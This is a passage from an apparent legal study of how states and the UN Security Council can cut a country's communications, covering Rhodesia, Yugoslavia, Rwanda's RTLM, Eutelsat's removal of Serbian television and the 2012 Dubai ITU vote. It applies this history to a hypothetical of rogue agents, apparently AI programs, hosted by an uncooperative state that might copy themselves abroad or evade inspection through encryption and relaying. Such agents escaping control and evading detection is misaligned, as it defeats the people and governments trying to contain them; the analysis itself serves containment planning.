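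The compromise also left out the condemnation of Britain and the extension of sanctions to South Africa and Portugal. Nkama pointed out these omissions to Yost and Caradon when he urged them to vote for the compromise. Malik, the Soviet ambassador, called it weaker because it did nothing about the Smith government's supply routes. Jakobson of Finland, who had written it, conceded that it fell far short of what the African members wanted but said it was what was possible.

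### A question of will more than of law

In neither March meeting did any member argue that the Council lacked the power to cut communications. Yost had every reason to say so if his government believed it, since he called the measure extreme, inappropriate and ineffective. He came closest to a legal argument when he remarked that the UN did not have unlimited powers, and that its members had not agreed to give it in practice all the authority that the Charter gave it in principle, but that is a point about what states will support.

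France voted for resolution 277 but reserved its position on the statement that Rhodesia was a threat to the peace and on the emphasis on Chapter VII. This doubt had legal implications, but it concerned the finding of a threat under Article 39, which comes before any measures under Article 41. If the host state of rogue agents had friends on the Council, they would probably contest that finding too, because the text of Article 41 leaves few grounds for objection.

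The precedent is limited, because a failed draft creates no obligations and the absence of an objection is not agreement about the law. Rhodesia was also an unusually easy target, since it was not a UN member and Britain, the government with legal title to it, had itself asked for sanctions. A host state would very likely be a UN member with a recognised government, its own rights under the ITU treaties, and diplomats in New York to defend them. Still, Article 41 does not distinguish between the two kinds of target, and in 1970 nine governments were ready to use it in full.

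Calls to cut Rhodesia's communications continued after the veto. The General Assembly had recommended before June 1969 that the sanctions include all the measures in Article 41, and it repeated the request during the 1970s. The Council extended the sanctions to insurance, trade names and franchises in 1976. In 1977 it restricted the funds of Rhodesian offices abroad and promised to meet by 11 November of that year to consider further measures under Article 41. But it never ordered a cut in postal, telephone or other communications. It lifted the sanctions in December 1979, after thirteen years, when the rebellion ended and Rhodesia returned to British authority.

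## The 1990s: Yugoslavia's telephones left open, Rwanda's radio left on air

In April 1993 the Security Council extended its sanctions on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, to nearly all economic dealings, but exempted telecommunications and post. A year later the United States declined to jam a Rwandan radio station that was urging listeners to commit genocide, partly because government lawyers thought jamming would break the ITU's rules. In 1999 European governments took Serbian state television off satellites they jointly controlled, without a Council decision.

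### Resolution 820 and its exemption

The UN Security Council had already banned trade, flights and financial transfers with Yugoslavia in May 1992 to make Belgrade stop intervening in the war in Bosnia. The Council's *Resolution 820* (1993), adopted by thirteen votes to none with China and Russia abstaining, gave the Bosnian Serbs nine days to sign a peace plan and end their attacks. When they did not, states also had to freeze the funds of Yugoslav authorities and companies, impound Yugoslav ships, trucks, trains and aircraft, and keep commercial shipping out of Yugoslavia's territorial sea.

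The Council also prohibited, in paragraph 27, services, "both financial and non-financial", for any business carried on in Yugoslavia. It exempted telecommunications, postal services and certain legal services, so a foreign telephone company could keep connecting calls to Belgrade without seeking approval. Any other service, even one needed for humanitarian purposes, required case-by-case approval from the Council's sanctions committee. The Independent's *How the embargo will bite* (1993) noted that personal travel also remained unrestricted.

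An exemption is normally needed only where the general rule would otherwise apply. To connect an international call, a foreign carrier must exchange traffic with the local telephone company. Because that company is a business, the ban on services could have stopped most calls to Yugoslavia. Council members apparently assumed they had the power to stop these calls and chose not to use it. This inference is not very strong, because drafters also write exemptions to remove doubt, but it is consistent with the text of Article 41.

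The resolution gives no reason for the exemption. The reason may simply be that mediators had to reach the government in Belgrade and families divided by the war had to reach one another. The Council judged that it could put extreme economic pressure on a country without cutting its telephones. It exempted telecommunications and post again in September 1994, when it banned business services to the parts of Bosnia that Serb forces held.

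Paragraph 27 also shows how a broad sanctions resolution could disconnect a country without mentioning communications. If the Council banned services to businesses in a state that hosted rogue agents and left out the telecommunications exemption, foreign carriers would probably have to stop exchanging traffic with that state's networks. If it copied the exemption, the agents would stay connected, though foreign companies might have to stop selling computing power to businesses there. A drafter today would have to settle whether rented computing counts as "telecommunications", a question that did not matter in 1993.

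### Sanctions from 1985 to 1999

The United Nations study of practice under Article 41 summarises all the sanctions the Council imposed or maintained in those fifteen years, and none of the measures it describes cut telephone, telegraph, postal or data links.

| Target | What states had to stop or restrict |
|---|---|
| Iraq (from 1990) | Nearly all trade, transfers of funds, air transport |
| Libya (1992–93) | Flights, arms, airline offices, some funds, diplomatic staff |
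| Serbia and Montenegro (1992–93) | Nearly all trade, flights, finance, shipping, business services except telecommunications, post and some legal services |
| UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement (1993–98) | Arms, fuel, leaders' travel, offices abroad, aircraft, funds, uncertified diamonds, official contacts |
| Haiti (1993–94) | Arms, fuel, funds, many flights, officers' travel, later most trade |
| Serb-held parts of Bosnia (1994) | Business services with the same exemption, leaders' travel, river traffic |
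| Sudan (1996) | Diplomatic staff, officials' travel, and flights under a ban that never took effect |
| Sierra Leone (1997) | Arms, fuel, the military junta's travel |
| The Taliban (1999) | Flights, funds |
| Liberia, Somalia, Rwanda (from 1992–94) | Arms |

The Council came closest to banning communication in 1998, when it required states to prevent official contacts with UNITA's leaders in areas that the Angolan government did not control. Telephone companies could still carry calls to those areas. The trade bans on Iraq and Yugoslavia also let foreign carriers connect calls, but they could have damaged both countries' networks over time because telephone exchanges and cables, unlike food and medical supplies, could not enter freely.

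The Council also voted on drafts that would have gone further. In April 1987 two permanent members, Britain and the United States, vetoed a draft that invoked Article 41 and would have imposed "comprehensive mandatory sanctions" on South Africa over its occupation of Namibia. The study does not list a break in communications among the draft's measures. The word "comprehensive" alone is poor evidence that the sponsors wanted such a break, since the "comprehensive" sanctions on Yugoslavia left the telephones working.

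The study contains no precedent for cutting a country's telecommunications, and two explicit decisions to leave them open. Its summaries are selective, but they are unlikely to have omitted an order to disconnect a whole country. The study ends in 1999, so it does not cover the sanctions the Council imposed on North Korea in 2006 or other later cases. The lack of a precedent also does not mean that the Council lacked the power, since it had no precedent for creating a criminal court when it first did so in 1993.

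### What RTLM broadcast

Cutting off Yugoslavia's telephones would at most have pressured its government. In Rwanda the radio broadcasts were part of the danger, so Rwanda is a closer parallel to rogue agents that attack or spread through a country's links.

On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, and within hours soldiers and militias from the Hutu majority began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu. They killed between half a million and a million people in about a hundred days. Mann's *Rwandan Radios* (1994), a State Department memo, describes Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) as a private station in Kigali, the capital, that broadcast anti-Tutsi invective and had ties to an extremist Hutu party. It was one of three main stations, along with the government's and one run by the Tutsi-led rebels.

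Ferroggiaro (2001), who edited a collection of declassified American documents on the genocide, describes how RTLM urged people to join in, shamed those who held back, and in many cases named people to be killed and told listeners where to find them. Its broadcasts could also save lives. Metzl (1997), in *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming*, describes a journalist who heard his name on air, telephoned the station repeatedly until it withdrew the accusation, and survived. Militiamen released a captured car mechanic after RTLM called for it.

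Senator Edward Kennedy's *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (1994) gives broader evidence of the station's influence. RTLM appealed for an end to the killing on one day in mid-May, apparently because the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was about to visit. Human rights organisations noted a marked drop in civilian deaths that day. After the High Commissioner left, both the calls for murder and the killings resumed. This suggests the broadcasts had an effect, but the same leaders may have given the militias matching orders by other means. Some of the station's reputation is also hard to verify. Kennedy quoted a famous appeal for help in filling half-empty graves, which Li (2004), in *Echoes of violence*, treats only as something an announcer is reputed to have said.

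### The requests to jam it and the American answer

On 3 May the US Committee for Refugees, a private organisation, called on the US government to jam RTLM at once, and reported that American military personnel had told it they could do so almost immediately. Kennedy wrote on 1 June, asking the State Department to act with allies in the United Nations. He suggested using an aircraft that could jam the station from a neighbouring country's airspace. By 11 July, thirty-four aid groups had signed a joint appeal for urgent international action.

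Some people also wanted the French army to do it. A French presidential adviser later claimed that France had been willing but could not find the transmitter. Human Rights Watch rejected that explanation.

The Pentagon had considered jamming the radio since late April. On 5 May its top policy official, Frank Wisner, advised the White House that jamming would be ineffective and expensive, and that helping the relief effort would be wiser. According to The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda*, Wisner mentioned Rwanda's mountains and the danger to a slow, propeller-driven aircraft.

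Kennedy's letter made the Pentagon look at the question again. A memo of 9 June, one of the papers in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994), sets out its objections in more detail:

- No transmitter on the ground outside Rwanda would work, which left only Commando Solo, an Air National Guard aircraft built for broadcasting and jamming.
- Flying it cost about $8,500 an hour, and it needed fairly safe airspace because it could hardly defend itself.
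- To be fully effective it would have to jam RTLM around the clock until the massacres ended.
- Lawyers at the State and Defense Departments considered unilateral jamming "troublesome legally" because it would violate international agreements on transmissions.
- Jamming through the UN would probably need a Chapter VII mandate, which did not exist.
- Either way, whoever did the jamming would no longer look neutral.

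At $8,500 an hour, continuous jamming would have cost $204,000 a day. Jamming from the date of the memo until the rebels took Kigali on 4 July would have cost about $5 million. The Pentagon still had about $8 million for transporting humanitarian supplies in July, so money cannot have been the decisive obstacle. The danger to the crew was more serious, although flying over a neighbouring country, as Kennedy proposed, might have reduced it.

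It is harder to say how much the legal objection mattered. Metzl, who interviewed officials in 1996, regarded it as a small but significant reason for doing nothing. The officials did take it seriously. According to a cover note to the June memo, even the State Department's lawyers had called jamming a "non-starter" in early May. But the same officials were reluctant to take almost any forceful step in Rwanda, which would have made them readier to accept a legal reason for caution.

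American officials did not want Rwanda cut off from the world. At a meeting on 26 April, they planned to insist that its government reopen the telephone lines and to launch their own radio campaign. The Security Council could have sought to silence a radio station and restore the telephones in the same resolution by treating each kind of link separately.

### The rule against harmful interference

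The agreements that troubled the lawyers include the ITU's basic treaties. Article 45 of the present ITU Constitution bans all stations, "whatever their purpose", from causing harmful interference, and earlier treaties did so in nearly the same words. An annex to the Constitution defines harmful interference as interference that endangers navigation or safety services, or that "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" a radio service operating in accordance with the Radio Regulations. Jamming is meant to obstruct, so it fits the definition whenever the jammed station is protected.

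That protection depends on how a station transmits. The Radio Regulations cover technical matters such as frequencies and power, and Article 45 has no exception for a station that incites murder. If RTLM kept to the technical rules, jamming it would have breached the ITU treaty, however criminal its programmes were. Article 48's partial exemption for military radio would not have helped much, because the purpose of a jamming aircraft is to cause interference.

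The rule is weakly enforced. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board considered complaints about interference with French and Swedish satellite networks that seemed to come from around Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka. Advanced Television's *EU satellites disrupted by Russia* (2024) reports that in two cases war videos in Russian replaced Disney programmes. The main consequences were statements in which the Board expressed "grave concern" and the ITU called the disruptions "extremely worrisome and unacceptable". A government that jammed a genocidal station would have faced a complaint in Geneva at worst, so the lawyers in Washington worried less about punishment than about breaking a rule the United States wanted others to keep.

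It had good reason to want that. The Soviet Union began jamming American and British broadcasts in 1948 and had about a thousand jamming stations running within a year or so. In 1950 the UN General Assembly condemned such interference as a denial of people's right to be informed. But the Assembly was concerned with governments that kept foreign news from their own people. A foreign aircraft that silenced a Rwandan station inside Rwanda would also have raised a problem of sovereignty, which only the Council, not the ITU, could have removed.

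### Metzl's argument and Article 103

Metzl argued that jamming RTLM could have been lawful, especially if the Security Council had authorised it. Dale (2001) also treated the Council's Chapter VII powers as the legal basis for jamming such broadcasts.

Freedom of speech was the easier obstacle. The 1948 Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to genocide punishable. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows limits on expression and requires states to prohibit incitement to racial violence. Metzl also cites the conviction of Julius Streicher, a Nazi publisher, at Nuremberg in 1946. The Rwanda tribunal's judges later confirmed this view when they upheld the conviction of one of RTLM's founders for broadcasts after 6 April. But these rules concern what a speaker may say, and do not permit a foreign state to break the ITU treaty or enter Rwandan airspace.

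A Council decision could have overcome both difficulties, since Article 41 lists radio among the communications the Council may interrupt. The Pentagon memo was right that no mandate for jamming existed on 9 June, but the Council had already taken the harder step on 17 May, when it found a threat to the peace in Rwanda and imposed an arms embargo under Chapter VII. It did so even though the government responsible for the genocide held a non-permanent seat. If the Council had been willing, it could have filled the gap the lawyers had found by adopting one more paragraph, on radio.

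Article 103 of the Charter would then have governed the conflict with the ITU treaty, but its effect would have depended on the resolution's wording. If the Council had decided that states *shall* interrupt RTLM's signal, Article 103 would have put that Charter obligation above the ITU rule on harmful interference. But only a few governments owned suitable aircraft, and the Council usually authorises willing states to undertake dangerous missions instead of ordering them to. Article 103 mentions only obligations, which an authorisation does not create.

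Judges have disagreed about that gap. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Article 103 also covers acts that the Council has merely authorised. The case concerned Al-Jedda, whom British forces had detained in Iraq without trial. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the same case and found no conflict for Article 103 to resolve, because the Council had not obliged Britain to detain him. The court required clear language before it would read a resolution as overriding human rights. The British judges' reading fits the Council's practice better, since an authorisation would have little effect if any older treaty could override it.

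The Council can avoid the problem by naming the treaties it means to set aside. It came close to this in resolution 820, where it asked states to help the countries along the Danube enforce the sanctions "notwithstanding the restrictions on navigation" in the agreements that apply to the river. The Council could have used similar wording to set aside the ITU's rules on interference in a resolution on jamming, and it could set aside all the ITU's rules in a resolution isolating a host state.

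Without a Council decision, Metzl's case is much weaker. Article 103 does not help a state acting alone, because that state is not carrying out a Charter obligation. The Genocide Convention does oblige its parties to prevent genocide, but the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state may do so only within the limits of international law. If the United States had sent an aircraft to jam RTLM on its own authority, it would have needed some other legal excuse for breaking the ITU rule, though there is a strong moral argument that it should have done so anyway.

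On 22 June the Council authorised a French-led force to use all necessary means to protect civilians at risk in Rwanda. The authorisation did not mention radio, but stopping broadcasts that told killers where to find their victims is a fairly obvious way to protect civilians. After that, the lack of a mandate was a poor excuse for France not to stop RTLM, which was still on air in July.

In July 1995 American officials discussed a similar station near the border between Burundi and Zaire, where Hutu extremists were broadcasting against Tutsi. The Pentagon's special operations office suggested that if neither country's forces could find and destroy the transmitter, the United States might help Burundi's government obtain jamming equipment and learn to use it. This is legally much simpler, at least while the station is on Burundian soil, because a government may silence an unlicensed transmitter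 on its own territory and accept foreign help to do so. The same applies to rogue agents in a country whose government wants them gone, but the case is difficult when the government refuses to cooperate.

### Eutelsat and Serbian television, 1999

In March 1999, without the Council's authorisation, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of the Albanian majority in Kosovo. Its targets included the studios, antennas and relay stations of the Serbian state broadcaster, RTS. RTS still reached homes across the Balkans through satellites belonging to Eutelsat, an intergovernmental organisation in which most NATO members had a say. RTS could also use the satellite feed to resume broadcasting at home if bombs destroyed its relay stations. *Serb TV Gets Notice It's Canceled* (Pearlstein, 1999) quotes a NATO ambassador calling this "quite embarrassing".

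After nearly two months of pressure from NATO, Eutelsat's member states voted to stop carrying the channel. Pearlstein reports 31 votes in favour. Russia, Belarus and Armenia voted against, and Greece, Ukraine and the Vatican abstained. The vote took place on Thursday 20 May. Eutelsat's Assembly of Parties, where its member governments sit, met in Cardiff that day, according to a Luxembourg bill, *Projet de loi 4786* (Polfer, 2001). The governments therefore almost certainly made the decision, although the Serbian Ministry of Information (1999) blamed a "Board of Directors". The signal stopped at 6 p.m. GMT on 26 May.

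The reported legal ground for the cut was a provision of Eutelsat's charter against broadcasts designed to promote ethnic hatred, not the ITU's clauses on stoppage and suspension. The British government spoke of propaganda "inciting genocide and racial hatred". Neither the responsible British ministry nor Eutelsat had been able to give details of such broadcasts to ARTICLE 19, an anti-censorship group, by the time it issued its press release *Political Grounds Not Good Enough for Serb TV Ban* (1999) two days after the cut. ARTICLE 19 accepted that incitement to genocide would justify action against a broadcaster, but not that political propaganda would. White (1999), the head of the International Federation of Journalists, asked Eutelsat what the legal basis was and whether RTS had been able to answer the complaint. He also asked why Eutelsat had done nothing during the Bosnian war, when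 journalists' groups had protested about racial hatred on the same station.

Reporters sans frontières' *Rebroadcasts of Serbian state television suspended* (1999) calls RTS a propaganda tool of President Milošević's government, but condemns the station's removal as an attack on the free circulation of information and urges Western governments to support independent Serbian media instead.

The evidence of incitement was much stronger in Rwanda than in Yugoslavia, because human rights groups could cite specific broadcasts and dates. Yet governments left RTLM on air and had RTS removed from Eutelsat's satellites, partly because the law treated the two actions differently. Jamming RTLM would have meant interfering with someone else's transmitter. Eutelsat only had to stop relaying RTS through its own satellites, so the rule on harmful interference did not apply and nobody had to enter Yugoslav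 territory.

No Council decision required or authorised the cut. The Council had ended its Bosnia-era sanctions in 1996, and its 1998 embargo over Kosovo covered only arms and training for terrorism. Eutelsat's members therefore could not rely on Article 103 to justify breaking a promise to Yugoslavia. The Serbian ministry claimed that they had broken one, since RTS was a shareholder in Eutelsat and had paid what it owed. If Eutelsat's charter contained the provision Pearlstein describes, the merit of that claim would depend on whether RTS had broken the provision and whether Eutelsat had followed its own procedures, and Eutelsat's critics could get no answer on either point.

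Governments that control a carrier can evidently stop it serving a customer in another country without going to the Council. However, the vote covered only one broadcaster on one organisation's satellites, and the method is now harder to repeat. Eutelsat transferred its satellites to a private company in 2001. To take a host state's traffic off such a network today, governments would have to find a legal power to give orders to the company and to every other carrier that served the country.

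## The ITU's stoppage and suspension clauses and the 2012 dispute over a right of access

The ITU treaties let a government cut off another country's telecommunications without asking the Security Council, the ITU or the country concerned. They also commit members to keep international traffic moving, so the permission has to be read together with that commitment. In December 2012, a majority of governments at an ITU conference in Dubai voted to recognise a "right of access" to international services. This right probably doesn't limit the power to disconnect a state, although it appears to.

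### The public's right to correspond

In Article 33 of the ITU Constitution, members recognise the public's right to use the international service, on the same terms for all users in each category. The ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), which contains the regulations agreed in Dubai, defines "the public" as the population, including governmental and legal bodies. Under that definition, rogue agents have no right to use the service, but the people and companies that share their networks do.

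Governments have always combined this right with broad exceptions. In the Paris convention of 1865, the European founders of the telegraph union opened the international telegraph to everyone but kept the power to stop private messages and to suspend the service. The St Petersburg convention of 1875, the basic telegraph treaty until the 1930s, kept the same principles. Article 7 let a government stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Article 8 let it suspend the service indefinitely, either generally or only on certain lines and for certain kinds of correspondence, if it immediately told the other governments.

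The present clauses closely follow the old ones. One difference is that the 1875 text referred to suspending certain "lines", while Article 35 of the ITU Constitution refers to "certain relations". The Dubai regulations define a relation as the exchange of traffic between two terminal countries, directly or through a third. A government can therefore suspend service with a country without listing the routes.

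The present text also omits the words "for an indefinite time" but sets no time limit, so a government can probably still suspend service until its reason for doing so has gone. A host state could argue that a suspension with no conceivable end is really a termination, but that argument would be weak while the agents were still running.

### Stopping particular messages

Article 34 covers stoppage. Under its first paragraph, a member that stops a private telegram must immediately notify the office where it originated, unless the notice itself might endanger the state's security. The second paragraph lets members cut off "any other private telecommunications", which includes data traffic, on the same grounds as telegrams, but doesn't require them to notify anyone.

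| | Stoppage (Article 34) | Suspension (Article 35) |
|---|---|---|
| What a member can halt | Particular private communications | All international service, or service with chosen countries or of chosen kinds |
| Grounds | Apparent danger to the state's security, or conflict with its laws, public order or decency | None required |
| National law | The member must act in accordance with it | Not mentioned |
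| Notice | To the office of origin, for telegrams only | To every other member, immediately, through the Secretary-General |
| Government messages | Not covered | Covered |

A communication only has to "appear" dangerous, and the government that wants to stop it decides whether it does. But the danger must be to that government's own state. If agents in the host state were attacking one country's banks through cables in a second country, the second country could not rely on the danger to the banks. It could still rely on its own criminal law if that law prohibited using its networks for such an attack.

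A carrier can stop particular messages only if it can recognise them. Under Article 37, members promise to take all possible measures, compatible with the system in use, to keep international correspondence secret, but they reserve the right to pass it to the competent authorities in order to apply their own laws or carry out treaties. A government may therefore have traffic from the host state inspected for signs of the agents, if its national law permits. Inspection would work against agents that used a few known addresses, but much less well against agents that encrypted their traffic and sent it through other people's machines.

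The restriction to private communications is unlikely to protect the agents themselves. The ITU Constitution defines government telecommunications as those sent by heads of state, ministers, commanders-in-chief, diplomats and certain UN officials and bodies, and a program running in a state-owned data centre is not on that list. But ministers in the host state might be using the same links, and a government would need Article 35 to cut those links completely.

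### Suspending service with a whole country

Article 35 is much broader. A member may suspend international service in any direction, "outgoing, incoming or in transit", without a finding of danger or a vote. The only express condition is that it notify the other members immediately. It does not have to give advance warning, which matters if the agents might use the time to copy themselves abroad.

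Notice seems to be a condition of the right to suspend service, because Article 35 reserves that right "provided that" the member gives notice. A government that suspended service secretly would arguably be acting outside the article. Under Article 9 of the Dubai regulations, the member must also report the return to normal conditions, and the Secretary-General must immediately inform all the other members. The 1988 regulations, which still apply to governments that did not accept the Dubai ones, also require members to report both the suspension and its end.

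It is unclear how often governments have given such notice. Neither the ITU Constitution nor the regulations require the Secretary-General to publish a register of suspensions, and there is no penalty for failing to report one. The number of notices would be a poor guide to the number of suspensions anyway, because a government that wanted to hide one could tell its carriers to stop service without giving notice.

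The rule in Article 35 began with the telegraph, but the ITU Constitution's definition of telecommunication is broad enough to include data on a fibre-optic cable. It covers any transmission of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. Some governments do not want the ITU to deal with the internet at all, as the dispute in Dubai showed. But a host state would gain little by arguing that Article 35 does not cover internet traffic. If the ITU rules did not cover that traffic, the duty in Article 38 to keep traffic flowing would not apply to it either, and a member that cut it off would not need Article 35 to justify doing so.

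Article 35 settles a government's legal position towards other states, but the government still needs authority under its national law to give orders to private carriers.

### A carrier between the host state and another country

Suppose state B hosts the agents and will not act against them. A carrier in state A passes traffic between B and a third country, C. All three are ITU members, and the Security Council has made no decision on the matter.

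If the agents were attacking A's power companies from one data centre in B, A could first use Article 34 to order its carrier to drop all private traffic from that data centre, including traffic addressed to C. A would have to follow its own law but would not have to notify B, C or the ITU. Other traffic between B and C would continue.

If the agents then moved to other machines in B, A could use Article 35 to suspend its own service with B and stop carrying B's traffic to C. It would have to notify every other member, including B and C, at once through the Secretary-General. A would not need their consent and would not have to give them reasons or put the dispute to a vote.

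C might object strongly, perhaps because its companies rely on staff in B and the agents have never attacked C. Article 35 would still allow A to stop the transit traffic, but A cannot give C orders. C's carriers could send the traffic through state D, and if D's network connected to A's, some of B's traffic might enter A again, appearing to come from D. A would be entitled to stop that traffic too, but would have trouble recognising it.

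A's remaining duties to B and C would come mostly from Article 38. Its first paragraph requires members to keep traffic flowing, and a suspension is a permitted exception to that duty. The other paragraphs are harder to set aside. They require members to safeguard the channels and installations within their jurisdiction and, unless a special arrangement provides otherwise, to ensure that the circuits within their control are maintained. A can suspend service without damaging or neglecting anything. It could therefore tell its carrier to switch off B's traffic, but it should keep the cable in working order, and it could not rely on Article 35 if it let the cable decay or had it cut.

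A should probably let emergency traffic through too. Article 40 of the ITU Constitution gives "absolute priority" to telecommunications concerning safety of life and to exceptionally urgent epidemiological messages of the World Health Organization. Article 46 requires radio stations to accept and respond to distress calls from anywhere. The Dubai regulations go slightly further by entitling safety-of-life messages to transmission "as of right". A could argue that a priority rule only decides which message goes first on a working link, and so doesn't apply once the link is suspended. Article 40 can be read that way, but the argument doesn't fit the language about distress calls, and it would be hard to defend if people in B died because a call for help did not get through.

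Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility towards users of international services, particularly for claims for damages. A business in C that lost its connection to B therefore could not use the ITU treaty to make A's government pay. But Article 36 refers only to users, so it would not prevent B or C from complaining as states that A had broken the treaty. It also does not cancel the carrier's contracts. If the carrier in A had sold capacity to companies in B and C, each contract and its governing law would determine whether a government order excused the carrier from performing.

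If B or C did complain, the parties could settle the dispute under Article 56 by negotiation, through diplomatic channels or by any other method they agree on. If they adopt none of these, a party may resort to arbitration under the ITU Convention. The arbitrators would have little to review in A's decision to suspend, because Article 35 sets no standard for it. They could more easily examine whether A had given notice at once, protected the installations and kept emergency traffic moving. They would probably also expect A to have acted in good faith, as treaty parties must. A would hardly have done so if it had used the agents as an excuse to drive B's telephone companies out of business.

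### What the ITU itself can and cannot do

In this example, the ITU's role is to pass on A's notice. Even its supreme organ, the Plenipotentiary Conference, cannot order other members to join A or order A to restore service.

The ITU Constitution has no procedure for expelling a member. A member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Governments have sometimes excluded another government from meetings, as the 1965 Plenipotentiary Conference in Montreux did to South Africa over apartheid, but that exclusion did not affect whether foreign carriers connected calls to Johannesburg. Excluding a host state from ITU meetings would likewise leave its agents online.

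The Security Council could ask the ITU for help, but the ITU has promised help only in general terms. Article 49 of the ITU Constitution leaves relations with the UN to a separate agreement, which the two organisations concluded in 1947. In that agreement, the ITU promised to cooperate with the UN and its principal organs and to give them all possible assistance, in accordance with the Charter and the ITU's own convention. The principal organs include the Security Council, although the clause does not single it out. By contrast, the agreement between the UN and the International Labour Organization expressly includes help in carrying out the Council's decisions on peace and security. This difference would matter little in practice, because the ITU could do little more than circulate a Council decision, collect notices of suspension and advise on which links remained open.

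Article 48 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions both directly and through "their action in the appropriate international agencies of which they are members". If the Security Council ordered states to isolate a country, governments could not properly use their votes in the ITU to obstruct the order. Without a Security Council decision, each government would decide for itself whether to suspend communications, and the legality of a joint suspension would depend on more than the ITU treaties.

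### How a right of access entered the Dubai treaty

Several governments have wanted to protect states from being cut off in this way. On 29 November 2012, just before the Dubai treaty conference, ITU members meeting in the same city revised Resolution 69, a 2008 resolution on internet access. According to the ITU (2012), the revised text invited members to refrain from "unilateral and/or discriminatory actions" that could keep another member from reaching public internet sites. The invitation created no obligation, but its wording is aimed at the kind of act that Article 35 permits, since suspending service with one country and not with others is both unilateral and discriminatory.

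The Dubai conference met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, which cover traffic exchanged between countries and had not changed since 1988. Some governments tried to turn the idea in Resolution 69 into a binding rule. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Internet Issues Still In Draft New Telecom Rules* (2012) reported that provision 3.7 of the 11 December draft said members "shall refrain from" discriminatory actions that could impede another member's access to public networks. Much of the provision was in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark wording they have not agreed on. The chairman, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, left it out of his compromise text because he saw no way to reach consensus on it.

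The idea of a right of access came up again in the debate over the preamble, where delegates were already arguing about human rights. Western governments wanted members to affirm that they would apply the regulations consistently with their human rights obligations. The ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications Plenary 13* (2012) records Algeria's argument that each UN agency gives effect to human rights in its own field. In Algeria's view, the relevant right was health for the World Health Organization and access to networks and telecommunication services for the ITU.

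On the evening of 13 December, Nigeria proposed on behalf of the African governments that the sentence on human rights also recognise the right of all member states to access international networks and services. The ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications Plenary 14* (2012), a rough transcript of the session, shows that supporters gave different reasons. Botswana gave the clearest one, saying that the right was not a human right of the state, but that a government needed access to international services before it could provide services to its citizens. China held that human rights could belong to countries as well as to individuals. Sudan said that it had great difficulty accessing the internet and was suffering. It did not name a cause, but it was under extensive American sanctions at the time and may well have had them in mind.

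The United States, Britain, Sweden, Switzerland and several other governments replied that human rights belong to individuals, and that a telecommunications conference was not the place to invent new ones for states. Russia proposed wording on "nondiscriminatory access". Lebanon and Costa Rica suggested putting the addition in a separate paragraph from the one on human rights. This met part of the objection, but Canada still wanted no addition. The ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, advised the chairman to keep his own text. Togo then asked what purpose the regulations served if they did not recognise the right, and suggested that in that case the conference should have the courage to state the opposite.

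The chairman was about to leave the preamble as it was when Iran moved to close the debate and vote on the African proposal. Calling a vote was unusual because the ITU normally decides such matters by consensus. The motion to close the debate passed 93 to 0, with 16 abstentions. The conference then voted 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, to adopt the new paragraph, which recognises "the right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services".

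### Who refused to sign

Minutes after the vote, the United States said it could not sign the treaty, and Britain followed. Sweden said it would have to consult its government. When the conference closed, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so. The other 55 included the United States, the European Union's members, Japan, Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia, according to Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution*. The signatories included China, Russia, Iran, Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia and South Korea.

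The Western governments that refused to sign mostly gave reasons other than keeping their freedom to disconnect other states. The American delegate objected to provisions on spam and internet governance, and did not mention the new paragraph on access when he explained why the United States would not sign. The British delegate did mention it, but only because he feared that it would open the regulations to questions about the internet and content. The order of events does give some support to the view that these governments wanted to keep that freedom. Ermert reports that the vote on access ended the chance of wide agreement, and EDRi's *WCIT*, an account by a network of European digital rights groups, describes the vote as crossing a red line for several Western governments.

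The dispute over scope also began before the vote on access. The previous night, the chairman had asked delegates to raise their name plates and then declared a resolution on the internet adopted. Ermert reports that the United States and the Europeans already saw even the slightest implication for the internet as a reason not to sign. Kenya's position also suggests that opinions on access did not determine who signed, since the access paragraph was an African proposal and Kenya still held back from signing.

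There was also a dispute over which companies the treaty covered. The regulations apply to "authorized operating agencies", a term that Access Now, a digital rights organisation, thought governments might stretch to include internet providers. If the term does include them, the right of access concerns the internet more than the word "telecommunication" suggests. That would also explain why the governments that refused to sign worried about the treaty's scope.

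### Whether the right of access limits suspension

A host state threatened with isolation would probably quote the Dubai paragraph. It could argue that 77 governments voted to recognise its right of access, and that a member cannot respect that right while cutting off all service. In law, a treaty's preamble is part of the context for interpreting its provisions, so the host state might ask for a narrow reading of Article 35, under which suspensions would have to be short or leave a basic service running.

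The right of access is hard to reconcile with Article 9 of the Dubai regulations, which sets out what happens when a member "exercises its right" to suspend services "partially or totally". The governments that recognised a right of access therefore accepted in the same document that a member may suspend all services. They could have tried to resolve this by adding conditions to Article 9, but its only duties concern notice.

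The drafting history supports the same conclusion. Draft provision 3.7 would have required members to refrain from impeding access, a duty that another state could break. The conference dropped it and adopted a statement in the preamble that does not specify who must provide access. Some of the 77 governments obviously wanted more and accepted what they could get, so the change does not prove that all of them thought the paragraph was harmless.

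Article 35 of the ITU Constitution would have overridden even a binding duty in the regulations, because the Constitution takes precedence over them. To restrict suspension effectively, supporters of a right of access would have to amend the Constitution. An amendment needs the approval of two thirds of the delegations accredited to a Plenipotentiary Conference and entitled to vote there. In Dubai, the supporters had 70 per cent of the votes for and against the paragraph, but only about 65 per cent if abstentions are included.

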